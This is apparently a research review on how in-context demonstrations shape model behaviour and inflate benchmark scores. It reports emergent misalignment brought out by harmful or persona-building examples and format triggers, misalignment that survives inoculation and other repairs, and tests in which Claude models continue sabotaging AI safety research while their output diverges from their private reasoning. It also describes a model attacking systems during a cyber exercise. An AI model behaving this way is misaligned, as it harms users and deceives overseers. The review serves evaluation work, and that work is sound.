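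Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found the same effect without changing the models' weights. They put bad answers from one narrow field into the prompts of models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families, then asked harmless questions on other subjects. With 16 examples, 1% to 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the field. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent it, and larger models were typically more susceptible, perhaps because they are better at picking up patterns from a prompt.

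Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. To test this, they told some models to prioritize safety, which reduced misalignment, and others to prioritize the context, which increased it. This fits their explanation, but the Bayesian account predicts the same result, because an instruction to put safety first is also evidence that a careful assistant is speaking.

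### Answers to imitate and answers to read

Liu and colleagues investigated which features of the context lead a model to give misaligned answers. Their main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave none in 256 attempts without examples. They then drew ten separate sets of eight harmful answers about money and ten about extreme sports, and asked the model 64 questions with each set in its context. The model gave misaligned replies 30.6% (money) and 32.3% (sports) of the time when the answers were presented as demonstrations, but less than 1% of the time when they were presented as documents to consult. On the 35 questions that did not touch on money or danger, the rates with demonstrations were still 28.6% and 31.4%.

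A further experiment presented one set of financial answers in several ways.

| How the prompt presented the same harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with an open slot for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as examples of what not to do | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as reports of other people's cases | 0.8% |
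| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

Replies became misaligned only when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, which Liu and colleagues call continuation framing. Harmful text or a question-and-answer layout alone was not enough. When they kept the instruction to imitate but used safe answers of matching length, none of the replies were misaligned.

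The two highest rates come from conditions in which the prompt included an instruction to copy bad behaviour, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain them. The 37.5% rate is more worrying because that prompt contained no instruction to give bad advice, only the pattern set by the examples.

Demonstrations did much less harm as separate chat turns than when written out in a single message. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into the conversation history as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a software tool, and ended with a neutral message. On a new set of 35 questions from published tests of character traits, at most 4.8% of the replies were misaligned. On the same questions, demonstrations in a single message gave rates about 51 to 68 percentage points above those for documents, which were mostly zero. When the final message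 told the model to continue the pattern, Gemini did so about equally often after either kind of history (45 to 52%). Grok 4.1 did so after 19 to 35% of the assistant histories but no more than 2% of the tool outputs. A developer who pastes old transcripts into a prompt as plain text may therefore remove distinctions that protect some models.

The table gives the percentage of Gemini's coherent replies that were misaligned, which varied unexpectedly with the number of demonstrations. The false beliefs are included for comparison, as examples that are wrong but not harmful.

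| Demonstrations in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

The rate for financial advice peaked at two examples and was three quarters lower at 32, although under the additive formula, adding bad examples should never improve behavior. Refusals became more common as the prompts grew longer. A long run of reckless advice may itself make the model more cautious, but this test used only one collection of examples, so the cause could also be their particular content or the length of the prompt.

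Other models varied widely. With demonstrations, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies in 11 to 13% of cases and Kimi K2.5 in 2 to 6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but with only 32 replies per condition, a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of giving none. A very strong effect is therefore unlikely in these three models, but they could still misbehave at the low rates at the bottom of Afonin and colleagues' range. The Qwen3.5 result also seems to conflict with Afonin and colleagues' finding that the Qwen family was susceptible, though the two studies may have tested different versions.

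An instruction in the system message can also cancel the effect. When Liu and colleagues prompted Gemini to copy the harmful text, between 40 and 56% of its replies were misaligned. After they added a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence, none were misaligned in 105 attempts per condition. They did not try prompts designed to get around that message. Separate research on deliberate attacks shows that hostile context can also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

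### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Examples can make an aligned model behave worse even when each one is harmless on its own. Berczi and colleagues filled prompts with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music. None of them gave his name or mentioned politics or ethics. Llama 3.3 70B, an aligned model, gave Hitler's details when asked for its own name, birthplace, parents and year of birth. It did so half the time after about six facts, and almost always after 15.

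The model's answers to unrelated questions also became worse. Another model scored their alignment on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from about 92 to about 53 on five questions, and from about 91 to about 74 on a broader set of 38. The five include what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and a character shows easily in answers to such questions. It hardly showed in answers to many of the 38, particularly those about AI and society. The smaller drop is therefore a better guide to how the model would behave across ordinary topics, while the larger drop better indicates how bad its answers can get.

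GPT-4.1 took on the same identity up to about 90% of the time, but with 32 facts its score on the five questions was still between 70 and 80, compared with 20 to 30 for Llama. GPT-4.1 was less resistant than Llama to facts about the Terminator, the killer robot from the films. A single example led it to give evil responses about 44% of the time, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. A model's resistance to one bad character therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another. Many collections of odd facts, such as those about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, have no such effect.

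These answers could be described as role-play instead of misalignment, though a user who receives bad advice is no better off if the model was playing a part. A model that has answered ten questions as Hitler is arguably continuing a game that the prompt began, and Berczi and colleagues report early signs that the model sometimes treats its answers as an imitation. The result also refines Liu and colleagues' conclusion that harmful content is necessary, since the facts were individually harmless but together pointed to a harmful speaker.

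Berczi and colleagues also made the character depend on a formatting tag. They mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. Llama answered as Hitler when the new question had the tag, and stayed closer to its normal behaviour when it did not. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. A tester who asked only untagged questions would have seen a fairly normal assistant, even with all the Hitler facts in the prompt.

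### Models that look repaired

Training can similarly make a model behave badly only when the prompt contains a certain cue, with no demonstrations needed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three methods developers use to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. All three made models look aligned on the standard questions. The researchers then changed the prompts to resemble the bad training data.

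One method is to dilute the bad data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 1.4 to 8.7% of the time on versions of three of those questions that mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry. These answers went beyond cooking, so the model had learned more than to put poison in fish recipes.

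The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue there was a system prompt telling the model to put its answer inside Python code. The table includes this experiment and two others. In one, they trained a model on good conversations after the insecure code. In the other, the training requests gave a legitimate teaching purpose for the insecure code.

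| Model and training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Python format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

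Betley and colleagues reported that a benign reason for the insecure code prevented emergent misalignment. The last row shows that, in GPT-4.1, it prevented only the misalignment that their standard test could detect. GPT-4o, however, showed almost no misaligned behaviour even with the cue (0.3%). The third row is fairly encouraging about later training on good conversations, which left a small but measurable trace of the problem.

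The remaining method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour look requested, in the hope that the model will not repeat it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with training data that gives GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of the ten models they trained did so at most 1% of the time when the test had no system prompt. But when the test included the inoculation instruction, which asked for an unexpected character in role-play, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction that forbade unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when the test used wording very similar to that prompt.

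Training conditions closer to those in industry reduced the effect without removing it. In an experiment on deliberately false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt led to misalignment in 21.6% of answers when GPT-4.1 had trained on another model's output, and 11.6% when it had trained on its own. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that did. In that study, safety training removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

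They propose that fine-tuning on bad data makes bad behaviour more likely everywhere and also ties it to particular features of the training text. The repairs mostly undo the general increase. If so, no single starting point on the log-odds scale can describe such a model, because the starting point depends on seemingly irrelevant features of the prompt.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a way to predict which prompts will bring out the bad behaviour. They represented a prompt by its activations in the middle layers of the model before the bad fine-tuning, written here as a, and the training data by its average activations, c. The distance between them is

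distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

They calculated this distance for 822 real user prompts, then fine-tuned the models on bad data and scored their answers. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. This strongly supports the idea that the effect spreads outward from the training data, although they reported each model's best-performing layer, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger.

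Li and colleagues found no such trend when they used prompts to give a model an evil persona, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. That would count against Berczi and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning and examples act on the same underlying scale. But the choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that a small model with an evil system prompt had already answered harmfully, and a model with an evil persona is likely to answer those harmfully at any distance.

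### What a clean zero-shot score leaves open

A zero-shot score estimates how often a model misbehaves in one context, an almost empty one. The rate that users experience is an average over all the contexts in which they use the model:

overall rate = Σ P(context) × P(bad answer | context)

Suppose one conversation in 100 asks for an answer in Python format, and the GPT-4.1 model with 20% insecure code misbehaves in 31% of those and never otherwise. It would misbehave in about 3 conversations in 1,000. It would get a perfect score on a standard test, and adding questions would not reveal the problem unless they also varied the context. Removing demonstrations would not solve the problem either, because the Python cue is an instruction.

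A good zero-shot score is useful because many conversations begin with a plain question, but it doesn't limit how badly the model can behave in other contexts, and behavior there can get worse as the score improves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on most measures of alignment compared with Sonnet 4.6 but became slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, which are passages that a tester writes into the model's side of the conversation. Context can also improve behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the company's chat product improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single questions and in longer conversations.

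### Tests that begin from an existing transcript

Because earlier context affects a model's answers so much, some testers now start from a conversation or task already under way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research when they started from scratch. In a second test, another model wrote histories in which the agent had already begun a sabotage attempt, and each Claude model took over partway through. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

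The models thus look equally safe when they start from scratch, but differ noticeably when they are given a history that already contains sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, its output disagreed with its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such histories may be rare in practice, but a model could receive one from another model working on the same project. The institute does not know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

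During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the internet while stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To investigate the incident, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, which makes the attack hard to explain as an honest mistake about the setting.

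A model in a transcript test may recognise that it did not write the earlier turns. If it behaves well for that reason, the test makes it look safer than it is. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models histories of misaligned actions, let them continue, and then asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 said they were not in 88% of cases.

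The 88% is hard to interpret alone because Opus 4.5 had written no misaligned histories to compare against, and it might disown anything bad. Wang and colleagues therefore also used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. Opus 4.5 then detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. It often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything odd, and across models, detecting insertions was almost uncorrelated with resisting them (0.08). Asking a model whether it noticed an insertion is therefore a poor way to tell whether the insertion affected its behaviour. Some models also relied on accidental clues. Testing software had left hidden formatting marks in GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the marks substantially changed how often models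 disowned the messages.

A more natural approach uses real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write its own. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The typical prediction differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all traditional tests.

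OpenAI extended the method to agents by replaying 120,000 coding sessions from its employees, with another model imitating the software tools' responses. Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but the average error was a factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for recent private data.

Replaying real conversations estimates the overall rate in the formula above far better than asking questions on an empty prompt. It is less informative about bad examples, because an older aligned model wrote the earlier replies and most of them were presumably good. OpenAI also could not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages this way, and it still uses adversarial tests for rare but severe failures.

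## Experiments in which examples resemble the test questions

While contrary examples can lower an aligned model's score, examples that resemble the test questions can raise a score without making the model any better. This is why Huang and colleagues want tests without similar examples. How much scores rise depends on how many test questions have a similar example in the prompt and how much such an example helps.

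### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Suppose a share p of the test questions has a close likeness among the demonstrations. Let a be the model's accuracy on those questions without the likeness, b its accuracy on them with it, and c its accuracy on all the other questions. If the likenesses have no effect on the other questions, then

score without likenesses = pa + (1 − p)c

score with likenesses = pb + (1 − p)c

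Subtracting one from the other leaves

inflation = p(b − a)

If, for example, p is 0.3, a is 0.60 and b is 0.95, the score rises by 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. A model that gets 60% of every kind of question right would appear to get 70.5% right.

Because b is at most 1, the inflation is at most p(1 − a), so weak models can gain the most. If a better model answers 90% of the same questions correctly without the look-alikes and also reaches 95% with them, its score rises by only 1.5 points. Look-alikes therefore inflate scores and hide differences between models.

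The doubtful assumption is that the other questions are unaffected. A tester who retrieves new examples for every question changes every prompt, and an example can help honestly, for instance by showing what kind of answer the question calls for. If accuracy on the questions without a look-alike moves from c to d, the total change is

p(b − a) + (1 − p)(d − c)

Only the second term is free of near-copying. To find it, a researcher has to score the two groups of questions separately.

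### Copying the answer of the nearest example

One way to detect copying is to give the model a demonstration that resembles the test question but has a wrong answer. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes an extreme version of this test, in which the demonstrations include the test input itself, labeled either correctly or incorrectly. The models usually repeated the duplicate's label. This supports the copying account of in-context learning, at least for classification and exact duplicates.

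This result seems to conflict with the finding that random labels do little harm in classification. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), models kept up to 95% of the benefit of demonstrations when the prompt contained only the inputs or only the set of possible labels, in the right format. The two results probably differ because a film review picked at random seldom resembles the one in the test, so the model is unlikely to copy its label.

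A model's training also affects how much it copies. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models fine-tuned with only similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models fine-tuned with contrasting examples.

Researchers now have better ways to tell whether a model is copying its examples or learning from them. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes a test for models that label images. The test compares prompts with true, shuffled and arbitrary new labels, and counts how often the model repeats the label of the latest example. A model can beat chance on the arbitrary labels only by learning them from the prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses tasks in which copying a similar example gives a different answer from applying the rules in the prompt.

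A safety test could use the same idea by showing the model an example in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then asking a harmless question with similar wording. A model that refuses the harmless question is probably following the example rather than judging the request.

### Retrieved examples and repeated questions

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, chose demonstrations by their similarity to the test question. Their method converts the test question and every training question into vectors that represent their meaning, then puts the nearest training questions and their answers into the prompt. In a trial on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest.

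Liu and colleagues also tested a system that skips GPT-3 and returns the answer to the nearest training question. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, this system scored 24.0%. GPT-3 scored 28.6% with random examples and 41.6% with retrieved ones. They conclude that the retrieval and the model work together, since neither does as well alone.

That comparison does not rule out copying as the source of the gain. A pure copier fails whenever the training set has no matching question, whereas GPT-3 can copy where there is a match and use what it learned in pretraining elsewhere. How much of the gain could come from copying depends on how often there is a match.

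Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets by hand, looking for training questions with the same meaning and answer. They found a match for between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions in each dataset. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matches the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 matching pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

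Lewis and colleagues also built a copier and scored it separately on the questions with duplicates. Combining their figures with those for GPT-3 gives a rough estimate of how much copying could contribute. The last column below shows this estimate, p(b − a), where b is the copier's score on those questions and a is GPT-3's overall score with random examples.

| Test | GPT-3, random examples | GPT-3, retrieved examples | Actual gain | Questions with a duplicate | Copier's score on duplicates | Estimated gain from copying |
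|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 41.6 | 13.0 | 32.5% | 69.4 | 13.3 |
| WebQuestions | 41.0 | 50.2 | 9.2 | 27.5% | 78.8 | 10.4 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 33.6% | 81.5 | 7.5 |

Copying could thus account for the whole gain on all three tests, but the estimate of its effect is probably too high. People tend to ask repeatedly about well-known subjects, so GPT-3 may answer more of the duplicated questions correctly without copying than its overall score suggests. If it already got 45% of the duplicated Natural Questions right (a hypothetical figure), copying would explain about 8 of the 13 points. The estimate's overshoot on TriviaQA shows that its close match on Natural Questions is partly luck.

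The cases that Liu and colleagues print include one in which a retrieved example contained the answer, and one in which the examples showed GPT-3 how to read the question but the model supplied the fact. In the first, the question was which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, and one retrieved example was the same question in slightly different words, with its answer. In the second, the question was where the Dewey decimal system came from. GPT-3 answered the Library of Congress with random examples and Melvil Dewey with retrieved ones. None of the retrieved examples shown for that question mentions Dewey. They are questions about where other things came from, such as the formula for the area of a circle, and two of the three answers name a person.

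Liu and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of help, using a different task in which the model writes a sentence describing a table. They divided the test tables by whether they shared column headings with the training set, and scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with sentences written by people. Retrieval raised the score from 31.2 to 47.8 on the tables with shared headings and from 25.6 to 32.9 on the others, a gain less than half as large. Retrieval also raised GPT-3's accuracy in classifying film reviews from about 88% to 92% when the examples came from a different collection of reviews, where near-duplicates are unlikely.

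So some of the benefit of similar examples does not come from duplicates of the test questions, but neither study measured how large that share is for factual questions. A researcher could measure it by running GPT-3 with retrieved examples on only the test questions that Lewis and colleagues marked as having no duplicate.

### Choosing examples by their test scores

A prompt can be fitted to a test even if none of its examples resembles a test question. This happens when a researcher tries many examples and keeps the ones that give the best benchmark score.

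Perez and colleagues distinguish tuned few-shot learning, in which researchers use a large labelled set to make choices such as which examples to put in the prompt, from true few-shot learning, in which they use only the few examples they have. They argue that a tuned method has in effect used all the data behind those choices, so a prompt with 5 examples picked using 1,000 others should be compared with a model trained on all 1,005.

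Choosing a good prompt wording without extra data is difficult. One method is cross-validation, which hides each of the five examples in turn and checks how well a candidate wording predicts it from the other four. This closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. About 27% of the time, the chosen wording was about 13% less accurate than an average one. Researchers who want a good prompt therefore have a strong incentive to look at more data, and the benchmark is often the most readily available source.

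Zhao and colleagues openly chose examples by their MT-Bench scores, to see how much better examples could improve a base model. They added each of 100 candidate examples to the URIAL prompt in turn and had GPT-4-Turbo score the resulting answers on MT-Bench. They kept the best candidate as the fourth example, then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth from a shorter list. They used GPT-4 as the judge for the final scores. They ran the search only on Mistral-7B-v0.2, then tried the same examples on a version of Llama-2-7B and on Mixtral-8x22B. The table gives first-turn MT-Bench scores out of 10, followed by AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates.

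| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-2-7B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL, three examples | 6.99 / 8.09% | 5.19 / 1.81% | 8.28 / 14.77% |
| With one selected example | 7.46 / 7.91% | 5.56 / 1.50% | 8.36 / 15.74% |
| With two | 7.69 / 8.38% | 5.57 / 1.84% | 7.79 / 13.20% |
| With three | 7.68 / 9.22% | 5.10 / 2.91% | 8.58 / 14.68% |

Two selected examples raised the score from 6.99 to 7.69 on the test and model used for the search. This closed about two thirds of the gap to the official fine-tuned model, which scored 8.06. Elsewhere the effect was smaller and uneven. The first selected example slightly lowered Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval, and the second lowered both of Mixtral's scores.

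Part of the gain is real, because most of the 100 candidates scored higher than URIAL alone, and adding 17 random high-quality examples raised the MT-Bench score to 7.22. Zhao and colleagues reasonably take the AlpacaEval result with three selected examples as a sign that the prompt did not completely overfit MT-Bench.

Some of the best prompt's advantage is probably luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If noise gave each prompt's score a standard deviation of 0.15 points (an invented figure), the highest-scoring of 100 equally good prompts would look about 0.38 points better than it was. Changing the judge removes some of this luck, but not the part that comes from reusing the same 80 questions. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their selection questions out of the final test.

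### Examples that change the result of a safety test

Demonstrations can also change which models look safe. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, asked 14 chat models the same safety questions in two forms. One was open-ended, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer was safe, and the other was multiple-choice, where the model had to pick the safer of two answers. Every model gave safe open-ended answers at least 85% of the time, but some did very badly on the multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call this gap "fake alignment" and argue that such models have memorised a style of answer without understanding what is safe.

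They then added one or three examples to the multiple-choice prompts.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 17.3% | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 58.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 69.3% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| InternLM-20B | 69.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 96.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Average of all 14 models | 50.9% | 51.8% | 55.9% |

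Adding a single example raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of the other seven, so the average hardly changed but the ranking did. Qwen-14B went from more than 10 points ahead of Vicuna-13B without examples to 16 points behind it with one. Scores differ by multiples of 1.33 points, which implies that the test had only about 75 questions, so small differences mean little, but ChatGLM2-6B's gain of 24 points with one example is too large to dismiss for that reason.

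Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples help models learn concepts about safety, but at least some of the gains could have a simpler explanation. In all five test questions they print, the safe option begins with "I'm sorry", and in four the unsafe option begins with "Of course" or "Sure". One example in this style is enough to show that the apology is the right choice, and a model can apply that rule without understanding the question.

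The scoring method could also explain the difference between scores with and without examples. A model passed a question only if it chose the safe option both before and after the testers swapped the order of the two options. A model that always picked option A would score zero, however well it understood safety, and an example might help it use the format properly. The scores may therefore understate what these models knew when they were given no examples, and overstate it when they were. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by rewriting the options so that safe and unsafe answers begin the same way.

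### One example and the inverse scaling tasks

A similar uncertainty affects research on inverse scaling, a pattern in which larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, which awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. In one winning task, Redefine, the prompt might define π as 462 and ask for its first digit. Larger models more often answered 3, the first digit of the usual value. Such patterns worried safety researchers because they suggested that making models larger could make some failures worse.

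In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 tasks. Only four still showed inverse scaling, and adding a single example to the prompt removed the downward trend from all four.

The contest's official one-example version pairs each test question with another test question drawn at random from the same task, and questions within a task often share a template. Wei and colleagues also ran a version with one fixed, hand-written example for the whole task. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest PaLM models on three of the four tasks. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

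| Task | No example: 1B, 540B | Random example from the test: 1B, 540B | Fixed example: 1B, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8%, 0.1% | 2.7%, 24.4% | 2.8%, 0.2% |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4%, 36.7% | 49.3%, 47.9% | 52.2%, 47.5% |
| Redefine | 71.5%, 44.1% | 64.8%, 69.1% | 69.3%, 65.3% |

On Into the Unknown and Redefine, the fixed example helped the largest model about as much as the random ones did. It also helped on the remaining task, Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model ignores an instruction hidden in the text it is processing. These gains did not require drawing a new example from the test for each question.

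The result was different for Pattern Match Suppression, which asks a model to give an alternating sequence, such as A, B, A, B, A, an unexpected ending. With the fixed example, the largest model failed almost every time, and the inverse trend remained. Examples drawn at random from the test may have helped because some closely matched the test question, though Wei and colleagues did not check this. The claim that one example removes every downward trend therefore holds only for examples drawn from the test.

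An upward or flat trend is also weak evidence of whether a model can do the task. Even with random examples, the largest model did worse than guessing on Pattern Match Suppression and slightly worse than guessing on Into the Unknown. On Into the Unknown, adding written reasoning to the fixed example helped much more than using random examples, raising the largest model's accuracy to 83.4%.

These tasks are meant to test whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior. An example of the right answer gives the model a new pattern to follow, so the test no longer measures only whether it follows the instruction. One can still defend using an example here, because "ending unexpectedly" is vague and a person might also want to see a sample.

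McKenzie and colleagues found that examples can create failures as well as remove them, even when every example is correct. In their Hindsight Neglect task, the prompt contains ten bets, each labelled as a good or bad decision. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The final question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happens to win. Taking it was a mistake because it loses $46.70 on average. Many larger models answered that it was the right decision, apparently because they had learned from the examples that winning bets are good ones. GPT-4 and the largest PaLM model mostly avoided the error.

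In another of their tasks, Repetitive Algebra, the prompt contains a series of solved equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a test equation whose answer is 39. A model can get it right without doing any algebra by copying the most common answer, but it gets it wrong if it copies the latest one. Results varied between model families, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave some models up to 72 examples. More examples improved the trend on most of the tasks, but they made every model tested worse at rounding numbers to a given number of significant figures. Few-shot results on one of these tasks therefore do not reliably predict results on another.

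### When similar or correct examples do not help

Likeness is not always an advantage, as Lin and colleagues found when URIAL's three fixed examples beat retrieved ones.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that small changes to correct demonstrations can make them harmful. They rewrote some of the demonstrations in a prompt but kept every answer correct. For instance, they turned a sentence praising a film into one that begins "I can't say" and changed its label from positive to negative. They then varied the share of rewritten demonstrations from 0 to 100% and tested the models on ordinary sentences.

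With 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B classified 96.4% of the sentences correctly when none of the demonstrations was rewritten and 56.9% when all of them were. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, while that of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. When Qiu and colleagues instead swapped in irrelevant facts, such as a statement that the sun rises in the east, the models lost little accuracy. The rewritten examples reduced accuracy more because they looked relevant. A small model may have learned from them to expect a reversal of meaning, then applied that reversal to sentences with similar wording but no negation.

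The rewritten sentences were still very similar to the originals by standard measures, including the kind of vector comparison that retrieval methods use. A retrieval system could therefore select an example that shares a question's wording and leads the model to the wrong answer.

The same study includes logic problems, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. The researchers added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled their order, without changing the reasoning or the answers. On the hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 57.8% right with clean demonstrations, 51.9% when every demonstration contained distractions, and 53.0% with no demonstrations. Clean demonstrations did not always help. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% without demonstrations and 85.9% with clean ones, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.3% without and 71.5% with. These differences are small, but they suggest that some recent models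 have little left to learn from a few examples of a familiar type of problem.

### Few-shot prompts and reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, respond inconsistently to examples. *Absurd World* (2026) tests models on problems with altered versions of real-world rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every problem correctly without examples, but 88 to 98% of problems correctly with them, depending on the rules. Most of the other models, reasoning or not, also did worse with examples.

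*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports a more favourable result on AIME24, a set of difficult competition maths problems. Several versions of DeepSeek-R1 were most accurate with one worked example, and further examples rarely helped and often reduced accuracy. The paper reports very large improvements over a prompt that asks for the answer directly, so its figures combine the effect of the example with the effect of prompting for step-by-step reasoning.

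*Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) found that, on physics problems, examples reduced DeepSeek-R1's calculation errors from 6 to 4 but increased a smaller model's from 2 to 10. The smaller model, which was trained on R1's outputs, also made more mistakes in identifying assumptions, rising from 2 to 18. With counts this low, R1's improvement could easily be chance, but the smaller model's increases are harder to attribute to chance.

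Examples also lowered most of the scores in Ben Shoham and colleagues' more recent medical tests. Those examples contained no reasoning. Worked solutions might lower scores less, so differences in format could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

All of these tests concern maths, logic, physics or medicine, where a reasoning model can often work out the answer itself. They do not show how look-alike examples would affect a test of honesty or refusal. If a model already behaves well on 98% of the questions in such a test, look-alikes for 30% of them could add at most 0.6 points to its score, but this small gain could hide 30% of the failures that the test was built to find.

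## What benchmarks and model reports say they put in the prompt

Readers can account for the effect of examples on reported scores only if they know what was in the prompt. That information is easily lost. The TruthfulQA paper, for example, describes its test conditions with unusual care, but later users ran the test in several incompatible ways, sometimes under the same label.

### The TruthfulQA protocol

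Lin, Hilton and Evans intended the 817 questions in TruthfulQA only for zero-shot use. They used "zero-shot" loosely, to mean that the prompt contains no TruthfulQA questions. They recommended that other researchers use the paper's "true zero-shot" prompts and settings so that scores would be comparable.

TruthfulQA's main comparison mixes two kinds of zero-shot evaluation. Most models received the default prompt, which contains six trivia question-and-answer pairs. The UnifiedQA models received the question without that prompt because their developers had already fine-tuned them to answer questions.

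TruthfulQA also tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3 model. People judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
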